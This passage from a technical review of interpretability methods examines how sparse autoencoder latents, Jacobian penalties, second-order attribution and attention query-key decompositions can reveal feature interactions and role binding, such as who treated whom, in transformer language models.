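The main tests used a toy transformer with 216,000 parameters. Across its four MLPs, Jacobian SAEs scored 8.5% better overall than ordinary k-sparse SAEs. They scored 24.5% better in the second layer and 9.6% better in the third, but 14.1% worse in the last. They also did worse in the first layer, perhaps because the penalty was poorly chosen. Greatly reducing the number of large slopes may therefore bring only modest gains when researchers remove connections, although results from such a small model are limited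 evidence.

Fillingham and colleagues could not train Jacobian SAEs effectively across whole transformer blocks, which also contain attention. Layer normalisation also caused problems because it makes every coordinate depend on all the others, so they replaced it with a function that acts on each coordinate separately. Their alternative, the Staircase SAE, reuses latents from earlier layers in later ones and needs no Jacobian. Across whole blocks, it scored 29% worse than ordinary SAEs, but 63% better relative to the number of possible connections, which is larger for Staircase SAEs. Whether they are an improvement therefore depends on the measure.

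*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) trains the code at one layer to predict the code at the next, in eight language models. In GPT-2 Small, a latent's five strongest links to the next layer made up 49.5% of its total link strength, compared with 20.6% for ordinary SAEs. The paper does not compare its method with Jacobian SAEs. The links are calculated from the dictionaries' weights alone, so they show possible connections rather than effects on a particular input. In GPT-2 Large, one latent for speech split into separate latents for content and attribution. If a passage quotes two people, however, links between latents don't show which speaker made which statement.

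*Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) also gives some theoretical support for making Jacobians sparse. It proves that when data is produced by a smooth, invertible function of hidden variables, favouring sparse dependencies can recover parts of the hidden structure, even if the function isn't linear. In the paper's example, two observations depend on the hidden variables Z₁ and Z₂, and a third depends on Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃. The theory guarantees that Z₃ can be separated from the other two, but a learned model may still mix Z₁ and Z₂ because they affect exactly the same observations.

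The guarantee doesn't transfer directly to Jacobian SAEs, because selecting the k largest latents isn't smooth. Zheng and colleagues also record only which slopes are ever non-zero. Z₁ + Z₂ and Z₁Z₂ both have non-zero slopes with respect to Z₁ and Z₂, so even perfect recovery of the dependencies would not distinguish them.

Farnik and colleagues tested their method only on the kind of MLP used in GPT-2, though they expected extending it to gated layers to be fairly easy. They also argued that new evaluation methods were needed before they could make a meaningful numerical comparison with transcoders, which replace an MLP with a wider, sparse one. Balagansky replied that both methods are meant to find interpretable circuits and that it would be useful to see how their results differ.

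### One position at a time

A Jacobian has a direction, because the slope of output latent i in input latent j differs from the slope of output latent j in input latent i. But this direction runs from the layer's input to its output, not from an agent to a patient. If an output latent about medical care has large slopes in both the "doctor" and "nurse" input latents, neither slope shows who treated whom.

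As with PolySAE's products, swapping the doctor and the nurse can change the slopes only if the two sentences have different input codes. If the codes differ because they mark the doctor's and nurse's roles, the slopes show how the MLP uses a binding that the input dictionary has already captured.

That could still be useful for checking whether "doctor as agent" keeps its large slopes when the sentence is passive, or whether new pairings of people and roles affect the same output latents as familiar ones. Farnik and colleagues did not run such tests.

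An MLP can combine information about the doctor and the nurse only after attention has brought both to the same position. A Jacobian SAE treats this information as part of its input, so it can't show which word the information came from or why an attention head selected that word.

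## Second-order attribution between internal features

Second-order attribution methods measure interactions between features, which slopes alone don't show. They give each pair of features a score for how much the effect of one depends on the other. Researchers first used these methods to explain predictions in terms of input words or pixels, and have only recently applied them to the latents inside a model.

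### Two definitions of interaction

Let f be a model's output, and suppose each of two features is either off (0) or on (1). Their interaction is

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

For "star" and "coffee" in the first section, this is 7 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 4.

If the features can take any value, the counterpart is the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂, which distinguished products from sums in the previous section. The Hessian is the matrix of all such derivatives. Integrating the mixed derivative over the square between (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives the difference above. For f = x₁x₂, the derivative and the difference both equal 1. But the Hessian describes f at a single point, where an interaction may not show up.

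ReLU networks are the clearest case of interactions that can't be detected from the Hessian. The function ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise, so the interaction is 1. But its graph is two flat pieces that meet along a crease, so its second derivatives are zero everywhere except on the crease, where they don't exist.

Saturated outputs cause the same problem in smooth networks. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a network that has learned XOR, a function that is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. The interaction between the inputs is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, but the network's output is almost flat around each of the four input combinations, so the Hessian is close to zero at all of them. *H-Sets* (2026), a method for image classifiers, uses the Hessian only to detect which parts of an image interact, and scores their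 importance in another way.

### Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues solved the ReLU problem by replacing ReLU with SoftPlus, a close, smooth approximation, without retraining the network. To deal with saturation, they averaged the second derivatives along a straight path from a baseline input x′, such as all zeros, to the real input x.

Their method, Integrated Hessians, builds on Integrated Gradients, which gives feature i the attribution

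φᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

These attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). Since φᵢ is itself a function of the input, we can apply the method again and divide φᵢ among the features. For two different features i and j, this gives

Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), both inputs equal α along the path, so the slope in x₁ is also α and its average is ½. Each feature therefore has an attribution of ½. For other inputs, the same calculation gives φ₁ = x₁x₂/2. This is half of the original function, so applying the method again to φ₁ gives ¼ to each feature. The attribution of x₁ splits into ¼ for x₁ alone and ¼ for its pairing with x₂. The same is true of x₂, and the four quarters add up to the output of 1.

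The quarters credited to single features are odd, because neither feature has any effect while the other is zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) argue in *Distributing Synergy Functions* that a method should credit a pure interaction entirely to the group of features involved. By that standard, Integrated Hessians wrongly credits half of the product to the single features.

### Shapley interaction indices

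The Shapley-Taylor index meets this standard for the product x₁x₂. It calculates the four-term difference for a pair once for every subset of the other features switched on, then takes a weighted average. The product has no other features, so the pair receives 1 and the single features receive 0.

The drawback is the amount of computation required. Thirty features have about a billion subsets, so researchers usually have to sample. Janizek and colleagues estimated that, even with sampling, a related measure, the Shapley Interaction Index, would take 1,000 hours for 1,000 examples with 500 inputs each. According to *SPEX* (2025), earlier indices could handle about 20 inputs. SPEX handles about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions matter.

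Different indices can also rank feature pairs differently for the same prediction. *Faith-Shap* (2022) compares four indices on a film review whose writer was "completely blown away". The three Shapley-type indices ranked the pair "blown" and "away" highest, while Integrated Hessians ranked a pair of punctuation marks highest.

### Interactions between words

Janizek and colleagues tested Integrated Hessians on DistilBERT, a small transformer that they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews. In "this movie was not bad", they found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler network that misjudged the sentence instead had negative interactions between "movie" and "not" and between "movie" and "bad". A positive interaction can also mean that two words are redundant. In another review, several negative adjectives describing one film interacted positively with one another because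 each extra adjective lowered the review's score by less than it would have alone.

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, tested whether such interaction scores recover a known grammar. They trained small networks to perfect accuracy on artificial languages to ensure the networks had learned the rules. One language required the first two symbols to match, and another required two types of brackets to be correctly nested. They then ranked each symbol's interactions and recorded the rank of its true partner. The evaluation score is 1 if the partner always ranks first and about 0.5 if the rankings are random.

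They also tested RoBERTa, a larger language model, after training it to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. Here the expected partner was the word's parent in a grammatical tree from an automatic parser.

| Test | Baseline | Shapley Interaction Index | Integrated Hessians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching symbols | zeros | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Matching symbols | well-formed strings | 1.00 | 1.00 |
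| Matching symbols | corrupted strings | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Nested brackets | zeros | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Nested brackets | other bracket type | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| English sentences | zeros | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| English sentences | padding token | 0.67 | 0.52 |

The baseline often mattered as much as the method. Replacing each bracket with one of the other type worked perfectly for the Shapley index, but ordinary words have no obvious substitute. A baseline of zeros did poorly on brackets but best on English, so a baseline that works on a toy task may not suit a language model. The plain Hessian needs no baseline, but it scored only 0.41 on brackets, compared with 0.93 on matching symbols.

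Even a perfect score on English would not show who did what to whom. In "the doctor treated the nurse", both nouns have "treated" as their parent. Strong interactions with the verb would show that both nouns depend on it, but not which one is its subject. The parser labels subjects and objects separately, but Jumelet and Zuidema did not test for those labels.

### Additivity residuals in SAE latents

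*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, whose approach the previous section outlined, applies the four-term difference to latents. Ma, Mei and Sala took the 16 most active latents at one layer and one token position in each prompt. They kept a random subset S and subtracted the contributions zᵢdᵢ of the others from the activation. They left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part the SAE had failed to reconstruct. They then ran the remaining layers and measured a number g(S), such as the model's preference for the correct verb form.

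The additivity residual SAR₁ is the share of the variance in g that the best additive model leaves unexplained, and SAR₂ is the share left after adding a term for every pair. If each latent independently has a ½ chance of staying in the subset, a theorem in the paper gives the share that the pairs explain:

SAR₁ − SAR₂ = (1/16V) Σ (average Δᵢⱼ)²

Here V is the variance of g, and the sum runs over all pairs. Δᵢⱼ is the four-term difference for latents i and j, and its average is over every subset of the other latents.

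For example, the "latte" scores for "star" and "coffee" are 0, 1, 2 and 7, with a variance of 7.25. The interaction is 4, so SAR₁ = 16/(16 × 7.25) ≈ 0.14. The best additive model credits "star" with 3 and "coffee" with 4, so it counts much of the interaction as single effects. Even for a pure AND, where neither input has an effect alone, SAR₁ is only ⅓. A small residual therefore means an additive model predicts well across random subsets, but particular latents may still interact strongly.

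The main tests covered 18 settings: six behaviours in each of Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. The behaviours included copying a name, recalling a fact and making a verb agree with its subject. The median estimates of SAR₁ ranged from 0.015 to 0.082. Adding pair terms improved predictions for new subsets in all 18 settings, raising the average rank correlation with the real responses from 0.978 to 0.996. Replacing the 120 pair terms with 120 random three-way terms worked less well in every setting, so the improvement did not come only from having more coefficients.

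Ma and colleagues also rotated the 16 contributions into other directions, keeping the same subspace and the same total. The SAE latents had lower residuals than the rotated directions in all 18 settings. In Mistral-7B, the median residuals for subject-verb agreement were 0.022 for the latents and 0.120 for the rotated directions, but the medians for comparing numbers were almost equal. SAE latents therefore seem to be better units for additive explanations than arbitrary directions.

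The residual also depends on how many layers are left to combine the features. For copying names in Mistral-7B, it fell from 0.177 at layer 8 to 0.020 at layer 24. The rotated directions mostly showed the same trend, so part of the fall reflects having fewer layers left.

In a separate test, Ma and colleagues added combinations of 16 published steering directions, taken from different layers, to Llama-3.1 8B and measured its accuracy on 1,400 exam questions. Adding 120 pair terms to an additive model raised the rank correlation of its predictions from 0.587 to 0.779 overall and from 0.317 to 0.713 in chemistry, but lowered it from 0.506 to 0.416 in law. Evidently, the extra terms can make predictions worse when the data are noisy.

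### A measure from compact proofs

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) derives a measure that takes less computation. A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that rebuilds activations at several layers from one shared code. The researchers wanted to use one to write a compact proof, which guarantees a bound on a model's loss with less computation than running the model on all the data. The proof is simplest if each feature has a separate effect, so interactions appear in it as an error term.

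At each MLP neuron, they call the feature with the largest contribution dominant. If feature i is dominant, its interaction with another feature j is

I(i, j) = (‖w_out‖ / N) · |uⱼ (w_in · dⱼ)|

Here uⱼ is the activation of feature j and dⱼ is its direction. The vectors w_in and w_out are the neuron's input and output weights, and N adjusts for the size of the residual stream.

This formula gives an upper bound on the error from ignoring feature j in the proof, so it can be positive even when features i and j simply add. Suppose that i contributes 3 to a ReLU neuron and j contributes 1. The neuron outputs 4, so the four-term difference is zero, but I(i, j) is still positive. A high score indicates that two features share a neuron, but not necessarily that they interact there.

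The measure is also asymmetric, since I(i, j) requires i to be dominant. This order reflects the size of the contributions, so if "doctor" contributes more than "nurse" to a neuron, that doesn't mean the doctor is the agent.

Still, the measure works well as a training penalty. In the small model TinyStories-Instruct-33M, the researchers kept only the dominant feature at each neuron in the second layer. This preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance with a crosscoder trained under the penalty, and 10% with an ordinary one. The two crosscoders' features were about equally easy to interpret. Removing features according to Shapley-Taylor scores gave similar results but took much more computation.

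Grouping 1,536 features by their interactions produced 73 clusters. Given examples from a cluster, GPT-4o chose the held-out member from five options 66% of the time (chance is 20%). One cluster contained features for key objects in a sentence. Such clusters show that features with related meanings tend to share neurons. This is closer to co-occurrence than to a relation between particular objects.

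### Choosing pairs and baselines

Searching for every interaction quickly becomes impractical. Sixteen latents at one token make 120 pairs, and Ma and colleagues used 256 altered runs per prompt to fit them. A sentence of 20 tokens with 32 active latents each has more than 200,000 pairs. Searching within one token at a time would miss the pairs that could link a doctor to a nurse, because those pairs join latents at different tokens. Jacobian penalties can reduce the number of pairs to test, as the previous section explained, but so far researchers have mostly tested small selections of pairs.

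In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in cells. One layer had 4,065 active latents and therefore about 8.3 million pairs, but the interaction tests covered only 20 pairs and eight triplets. The effect of removing two latents together was typically about 74% of the sum of their separate effects, and for three latents it was about 59%. Only seven of 5,000 measured triplet effects were larger than the sum of the separate effects.

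Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer's circuits are redundant throughout. But nearly all the tested groups came from a single biological pathway, where one would expect latents to overlap. In GPT-2 small, *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) found AND-like combinations among attention heads and MLPs, and these almost always joined components with different functions. A search limited to similar latents could easily miss such combinations.

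Internal features also need a baseline. Setting a latent to zero may produce an activation that never occurs on real text. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution, SAR₁ fell in eight of nine settings. An interaction score therefore applies to a particular change in the activation and may partly reflect the size of that change.

### Inferring roles from positions

*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) notes that attributing an output to feature i and then to feature j gives the same number as attributing it to j and then to i. A second-order score for "doctor" and "nurse" therefore can't show which one acts on the other, and neither can PolySAE's products.

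Token positions can supply some of the missing information about roles. A "doctor" latent is active before the verb in "the doctor treated the nurse" and after it in "the nurse treated the doctor". The two sentences therefore have different pairs of latents to score, even though each score is symmetric. For example, only the first sentence pairs "doctor" at the second token with "treated" at the third. But passive sentences reverse this link between position and role.

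The agent depends on an interaction between word order and voice, with the same pattern as XOR. We can calculate it from the log-odds in the doctor-and-lawyer example from Dawlah and colleagues. If we treat "the doctor comes first" and "the verb is active" as two features, their interaction is the total for the two agent sentences minus the total for the two patient sentences:

(8.75 + 8.37) − (−1.00 − 2.38) = 20.5

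This is twice the natural gap. A second-order score can therefore measure binding if researchers already know which two variables to combine and ask the model a question about roles. None of these studies of internal features used role-swapped sentences or tested unseen pairings, so it is unclear whether interactions between latents would show the same pattern.

Attention scores keep the two positions separate from the start. In a preliminary analysis, the crosscoder researchers subtracted the average activation at each position and divided a head's QK score into four parts:

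- The average query with the average key shows whether the head generally attends to nearby tokens or to the whole text.
- The average query with the specific key shows which tokens attract attention whatever the query.
- The specific query with the average key usually adds about the same amount at every position, so the softmax mostly cancels it.
- The specific query with the specific key shows which particular tokens attract each other.

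The last part is a sum over pairs of latents, one at the query position and one at the key position. In one example text, a single pair had a much larger coefficient than any other. These coefficients are ordered interactions, as in the first section's example of a query from "cats" and a key at "dogs".

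## Splitting attention scores into pairs of dictionary features

The crosscoder researchers write the QK score as a sum over pairs of latents. This follows from the score's formula, and the latents can come from any SAE. Each pair has a coefficient, and swapping the two latents usually changes it. A pair such as "verb looking for its subject" and "subject" could link a verb to the right noun, but only if the noun's vector already marks it as the subject.

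### From two vectors to pairs of latents

Let x be the residual stream at the query position, which does the attending, and y the residual stream at the key position. Leaving out normalisation and rescaling, the score is

(Qx) · (Ky) = xᵀQᵀKy

An SAE splits each vector into a constant, a weighted sum of directions and an error:

x = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + e

y = c + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + f

Here z and w are the latents' activations at the two positions, and e and f are what the SAE failed to reconstruct. Substituting both lines into the score gives

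score = Σ zᵢwⱼMᵢⱼ + terms that contain c, e or f

where the sum runs over all i and j, and

Mᵢⱼ = dᵢᵀQᵀKdⱼ

The coefficient Mᵢⱼ is the amount that latent i at the query position and latent j at the key position together add to the score when both have an activation of 1. It depends only on the weights of the head and the dictionary. The text determines the activations. If 50 latents are active at each position, 2,500 pairs contribute to the score.

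Swapping the two latents replaces Mᵢⱼ with Mⱼᵢ, and these are equal for every pair of vectors only if QᵀK is symmetric. A head multiplies two different vectors, so the antisymmetric part of QᵀK doesn't cancel as it would in a bilinear layer, which multiplies a vector by itself. In the first section's example, QᵀK has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). Its symmetric part gives a score of ½ to "cats" attending to "dogs" and to the reverse. Its antisymmetric part adds ½ to the first and subtracts ½ from the second, giving scores of 1 and 0.

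In *The underlying structures of self-attention*, Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) measured this symmetry in many trained models. Models like BERT, which are trained to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, had more symmetric matrices than models like GPT and Llama 3, which are trained to predict the next token. The next-token models also had a few columns with unusually large weights, so some coordinates of the attended token matter much more than others.

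Asymmetry alone is weak evidence that a head represents relations, since a matrix of random numbers is asymmetric too. A head can also distinguish subjects from objects with a symmetric matrix, as long as the feature "verb looking for its subject" has a larger coefficient with "subject" than with "object".

### A verb looking for its subject

Suppose a model like BERT, which reads the whole sentence at once, processes "the doctor treated the nurse", and the vector at "treated" has an active latent for finding the verb's subject. The vector at "doctor" has one latent for doctors and another that marks a subject, and the vector at "nurse" has one for nurses and another that marks an object. All activations are 1. The latent at "treated" has a coefficient of 3 with the subject latent and 0 with every other latent.

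The scores are then 3 for "doctor" and 0 for "nurse". If these are the only two keys, the softmax gives "doctor" an attention weight of e³/(e³ + 1) ≈ 0.95. Exchanging the nouns exchanges the marks, and the attention follows the subject mark:

| Sentence | "doctor" | "nurse" |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the nurse. | subject, 0.95 | object, 0.05 |
| The nurse treated the doctor. | object, 0.05 | subject, 0.95 |
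| The nurse was treated by the doctor. | neither, 0.05 | subject, 0.95 |

In the passive sentence, the head attends to the person who was treated, because it tracks the grammatical subject rather than the agent. Identifying who treated whom would require latents that mark the semantic roles of agent and patient.

The OV path then carries the noun's identity to the verb. In the first sentence, it adds 0.95 times OV applied to the "doctor" direction and 0.05 times OV applied to the "nurse" direction. A second head could attend to the object mark and write through different matrices. The verb's vector would then contain copies of the subject and the object, each transformed by different matrices, which is additive matrix binding.

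The head's rule also extends to new pairings, because the coefficient of 3 is for the subject mark, not the doctor. If a lawyer has the mark, the verb attends to the lawyer. If the dictionary has conjunctive features instead, the rule appears as many separate coefficients, and researchers have to notice that they are all close to 3.

### Normalisation, position, error and the softmax

Real heads complicate this expansion in four ways.

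Before a head reads a vector, the model normalises it, dividing it by a number that depends on the whole vector. Researchers can record that number on a given text and treat it as a constant, but an analysis that uses only the weights has no text to record it from. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, by Liu and Deng, normalises each latent's direction separately. In Gemma-2-9B, the resulting ranking of latents was similar to the ranking without normalisation, with average rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.99 across eight layers. This similarity is reassuring, but the comparison doesn't test either ranking against one that uses the model's actual normalisation.

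Many models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with its position. The score and all its coefficients then depend on the distance between the two tokens. Suppose a pair has a coefficient of 3 at distance zero, and the head rotates its vectors by 60 degrees per token in a single plane. The coefficient is 1.5 at a distance of one token, −1.5 at two and −3 at three. Real heads use many planes that rotate at different speeds, so describing a pair takes a function of distance rather than a single number. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* describes a way to keep one fixed matrix per head by applying the rotations to the token vectors. This simplifies the calculation, but a latent's direction then depends on its token's position.

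If the SAE has no latent for the subject mark, the mark's effect ends up in the error terms (those with e and f), and the list of pairs won't show why the head attended to the doctor. Vasson and colleagues' results on variables suggest that this is a real risk. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) and *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) look for matching query and key directions without a dictionary.

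The softmax makes attention depend only on differences between scores. Scores of 103 and 100 give the same weights as 3 and 0, so a large positive coefficient may make no difference if its latent is active at every key. To explain why a head attends to "doctor" rather than "nurse", researchers can subtract one score's expansion from the other's. Latents equally active at both nouns, such as a latent for people, then cancel. Attention also depends on the number of competing keys. If 21 other tokens score 0, a token that scores 3 gets only 49% of the attention.

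### Names in GPT-2 small

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, split up attention scores in GPT-2 small. Their prompts resembled Munigety's, with the giver named twice and the recipient once. They built their dictionaries from labels to avoid depending on an SAE. Each prompt had three labels: the recipient's name, the giver's name, and which of the two came first. The vector for a label was the average query or key over all prompts with that label, minus the overall average. Each query or key was then approximately a constant plus the vectors for its prompt's three labels.

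They examined a head that earlier research had identified as copying the recipient's name to the output. Most feature pairs contributed almost nothing to its attention scores. The giver's name in the query lowered attention to the giver, as expected. Surprisingly, the recipient's name in the query also lowered attention to the recipient. A pair of position vectors, one in the query and one in the key, distinguished the two people. Two other heads with the same function did not suppress attention to the recipient.

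Here the expansion identifies the cue that the head uses: the order in which the names appeared, combined with which name the prompt repeats. The repeated name always belongs to the giver in these prompts, so the head can find the recipient without any mark for "recipient".

Makelov and colleagues also tried conjunctive features, with a separate vector for each name in each position. These gave nearly the same reconstructions as separate vectors for names and positions. The difference between a name's two vectors pointed in roughly the same direction as the general difference between positions. A dictionary of conjunctive features can therefore hide a simple sum of name and position, much as Wattenberg and Viégas predicted for echo features.

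To test their dictionaries causally, they replaced one vector at a time. More than 80% of the time, the model then predicted the same next word as it did when they copied in the activation from a suitably altered prompt. In some parts of the circuit, though, the predictions often matched without any edit. With SAEs trained on ordinary web text, they often had to change 32 or more latents to get a noticeable effect.

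SAEs would also have given an incomplete list of pairs. In the queries of the name-copying head, SAEs trained on these prompts found latents for many recipients' names but few givers' names, although removing either kind of information changed the model's preference by about 0.5 logits. When the team weakened the information about recipients' names, the SAEs found more of the givers' names. SAEs can apparently miss a feature when another is slightly stronger, even if the head uses both.

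### Dictionaries trained on the attention pattern

Wynroe and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained dictionaries specifically for attention. They reasoned that much of the variation in queries and keys only changes scores that are already too low to matter after the softmax. An SAE that reconstructs the query and key vectors still uses latents to represent this variation.

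The first step was to train one dictionary to produce a layer's queries and another to produce its keys. The main objective was to reproduce the attention pattern, with a smaller penalty for errors in the queries and keys themselves. Without that penalty, the dictionaries could rotate the queries and keys together without changing the attention scores.

The second step was to select which pairs to keep. Each dictionary had 2,400 latents, and a layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads, so each layer had about 69 million coefficients, one for each pair of latents in each head. Wynroe and Sharkey multiplied each coefficient by an adjustable number, called a mask. They trained the masks to keep the attention pattern accurate while setting as many masks as possible to zero. In each of the three layers they studied, between 25,000 and 51,000 pairs remained, less than 0.1% of the total.

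Much of the reduction came from latents that were never active. These made up 80% to 95% of all latents, and their pairs could be removed without any loss. Among latents that were ever active, the masks still removed 80% to 90% of the pairs. Replacing the model's attention patterns with the reconstructed ones did little damage to its predictions.

Wynroe and Sharkey could make sense of some of the pairs but found many others hard to interpret. In one interpretable pair, a query latent active on months matched a key latent for numbers that could be days. In another, a query latent active on a large share of tokens matched a key latent for the marker at the start of the text. Heads often attend to that marker when they have nothing useful to copy, so this pair may effectively turn the head off.

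They also looked at the name-copying head that Makelov and colleagues had studied. In the pair that contributed most to the head's attention to names, the key latent was active on names in general. This pair explains why the head attends to names, but the giver and the recipient both have names, so it may explain little about why the head attends more to one than the other. Comparing the two names' scores would be more informative.

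### Rules for what a head writes

The QK expansion explains where a head looks, but not what follows from it. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, combined it with the OV path to write rules for latents in a head's output. They trained an SAE on the output of each head in GPT-2 small and used an existing SAE for the input. For an output latent u, each pair has two numbers:

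- The attention score is Mᵢⱼ, for query latent i and key latent j.
- The value score measures how much key latent j raises u when the head copies it.

If both are positive, the result is a skip-gram rule, [j] … [i] → u, which predicts that u will be active whenever j appears somewhere before i. For one latent in the first layer, the strongest rule was [If] … [then], which matched the examples on which the latent was most active.

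An absence rule arises when a different key latent attracts more attention but has a negative value score. One output latent followed the rule [://] … [com] and was active at the end of web addresses. The word "twitter" drew attention away from "://", so the latent was much less active on Twitter addresses. Someone who looked only at examples where the latent is active could easily miss this exception. In the first layer, more than a quarter of the output latents had such a distractor, and adding copies of the distracting word to a text lowered their activations.

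Some latents follow counting rules, which depend on how often a word appears. One latent in the first layer tended to be more active when "games" appeared several times.

Friedman and colleagues limited the search to the 100 key latents with the highest value scores and the 100 best query latents for each. They ranked these 10,000 pairs and tested whether the top-ranked ones could predict when an output latent was active. They concluded that about 100 skip-gram rules describe most output latents well, although accuracy was lower in later layers.

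The test was fairly easy, as they acknowledge. It compared the texts on which a latent was most active with random texts on which it was inactive, and few random texts come close to matching a rule. Sentences with swapped roles would be a much harder test. The rule [doctor] … [nurse] → u separates "the doctor treated the nurse" from "the nurse treated the doctor", but it also matches "the doctor was treated by the nurse", in which the nurse treats the doctor.

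The search is also poorly suited to finding roles, because it assumes that the head copies the content of the same key latent that attracts its attention. In the worked example, the subject mark attracts attention and the "doctor" latent supplies the content. A search that starts with the highest value scores would start with "doctor", which has an attention coefficient of 0, and could miss the subject mark. Friedman and colleagues mention this limitation and give a similar case, in which a head picks a token by its position but copies its meaning.

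### Pairs calculated from the weights alone

Liu and Deng computed the coefficients for every pair of latents in an SAE and every head in the next layer, without running the model on any text. They then applied the softmax across the whole dictionary, as if each latent were a separate token. A latent counted as a query specialist if, in at least one head, its top ten keys received more than 95% of its attention. It counted as a key hub if the ten queries that attended to it most gave it more than 25% of their attention on average.

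| Model | Query specialists, 95% threshold | Query specialists, 25% threshold | Key hubs, 25% threshold | Key hubs, 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.5% | 69.0% | 2.9% | 25.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.8% | 79.7% | 6.2% | 43.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8% | 28.8% | 0.9% | 8.0% |

These percentages depend heavily on the thresholds. They also depend on the dictionary. Llama's SAE has twice as many latents as Gemma-2-9B's, so each key competes with twice as many others. On real text, the competitors are tokens, each with many active latents. The formula also leaves out rotary encoding, so its coefficients describe two latents at the same position.

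Even so, the classification predicted real effects on attention. Liu and Deng removed a query specialist on a text where it was active and compared the result with removing another latent of similar size at the same token. Removing the specialist changed the chosen head's attention more in 93% to 100% of cases. For key hubs, the figure was 88% to 98%, but the effects were small in absolute terms, typically a change of about 0.001 in the average attention from later tokens. These results show that the latents affect attention, but they don't test individual pairs.

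Liu and Deng also found that latents clearly connected to particular words tended to have weaker attention coefficients, except in Llama's early layers. The two groups overlapped a great deal, but the latents that direct attention may often be hard to label from the words they promote. A role mark could well be among them, because "subject" doesn't correspond to any particular word in the sentence.

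### Attention as soft binding

In the worked example, the subject mark and the "doctor" latent are linked because they are active at the same token. The query matches the mark, and the head returns the "doctor" information. *Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) proposes that attention works this way in general, with the key holding a role, the value holding its filler, and the query matching the role to retrieve the filler. This resembles vector symbolic architectures, older schemes that combine a role vector with a filler vector and later use the role to recover the filler. Attention does this softly, because it returns a weighted mixture of fillers.

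Dhayalkar says the comparison works best when keys for different roles are nearly perpendicular, attention concentrates on a few tokens, and normalisation keeps the geometry of the vectors consistent. The example shows why the first two conditions matter. If the object mark's key overlapped with the subject mark's and scored 1.5 instead of 0, attention to the doctor would fall from 0.95 to 0.82. If there were 21 competing tokens, each scoring 0, more than half of what the head returns would come from words other than the subject. Dhayalkar expects real models to meet the conditions only partly, since their heads often serve several purposes and spread their attention widely. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how closely trained heads meet the conditions.

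A pair of latents can therefore show which mark a head attends to and which token carries it. This describes how the model uses a binding, but not how the mark reached the token, which depends on earlier layers. A direct test would be to swap the agent and patient marks in the keys and check whether attention moves to the other person. None of these studies did this or tested unseen pairings.

When a model reads "the doctor treated the nurse" from left to right, it can't mark "doctor" as the one who gave the treatment, because it hasn't read "treated" yet. An earlier head may have to copy information about the doctor to "treated" or "nurse", so that a later question about who gave the treatment can attend there. The key vector then contains information about both people, and the pair of latents shows who did what only if the dictionary can separate their roles.

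## Finding query-key subspaces without a dictionary

A dictionary may have no latent for the property that makes a head attend to one person rather than another. Researchers can instead look for paired query and key directions in the head itself, either by decomposing its weights or by comparing the queries and keys it produces on carefully chosen prompts. The second method has revealed directions that language models use to determine which items belong together.

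### Paired directions in the weights

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of simpler ones. For the matrix behind a head's scores, it gives

QᵀK = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each uₖ is a direction at the query position, and each vₖ is its partner at the key position. All of them have length one. The u's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the v's. The singular values σₖ are positive and come in decreasing order. The score for x attending to y is then

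score = σ₁(u₁·x)(v₁·y) + σ₂(u₂·x)(v₂·y) + …

These interactions are ordered, because uₖ and vₖ can be different directions. In the first section's example, where QᵀK has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), the sum has one term, with σ₁ = 1, query direction "cats" and key direction "dogs".

A head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 such terms, compared with millions of latent pairs in Wynroe and Sharkey's dictionaries.

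*Talking Heads* (2024) found that the full weight matrices of heads known to work together did not reliably match each other better than those of random heads, but single terms of the decomposition revealed some very strong connections. *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Pan, Philip and colleagues, 2024) applied the same decomposition to image models. In many of them, early layers attended more to similar parts of an image, and late layers attended more to dissimilar parts.

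Usually only a few terms account for a given score. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) counted these terms in GPT-2 small, using prompts like Munigety's about who received a gift. They treated the largest group of terms whose combined sum was zero or less as noise and counted the rest. The count was typically 20 or fewer, often only two or three, and was also small on ordinary web text.

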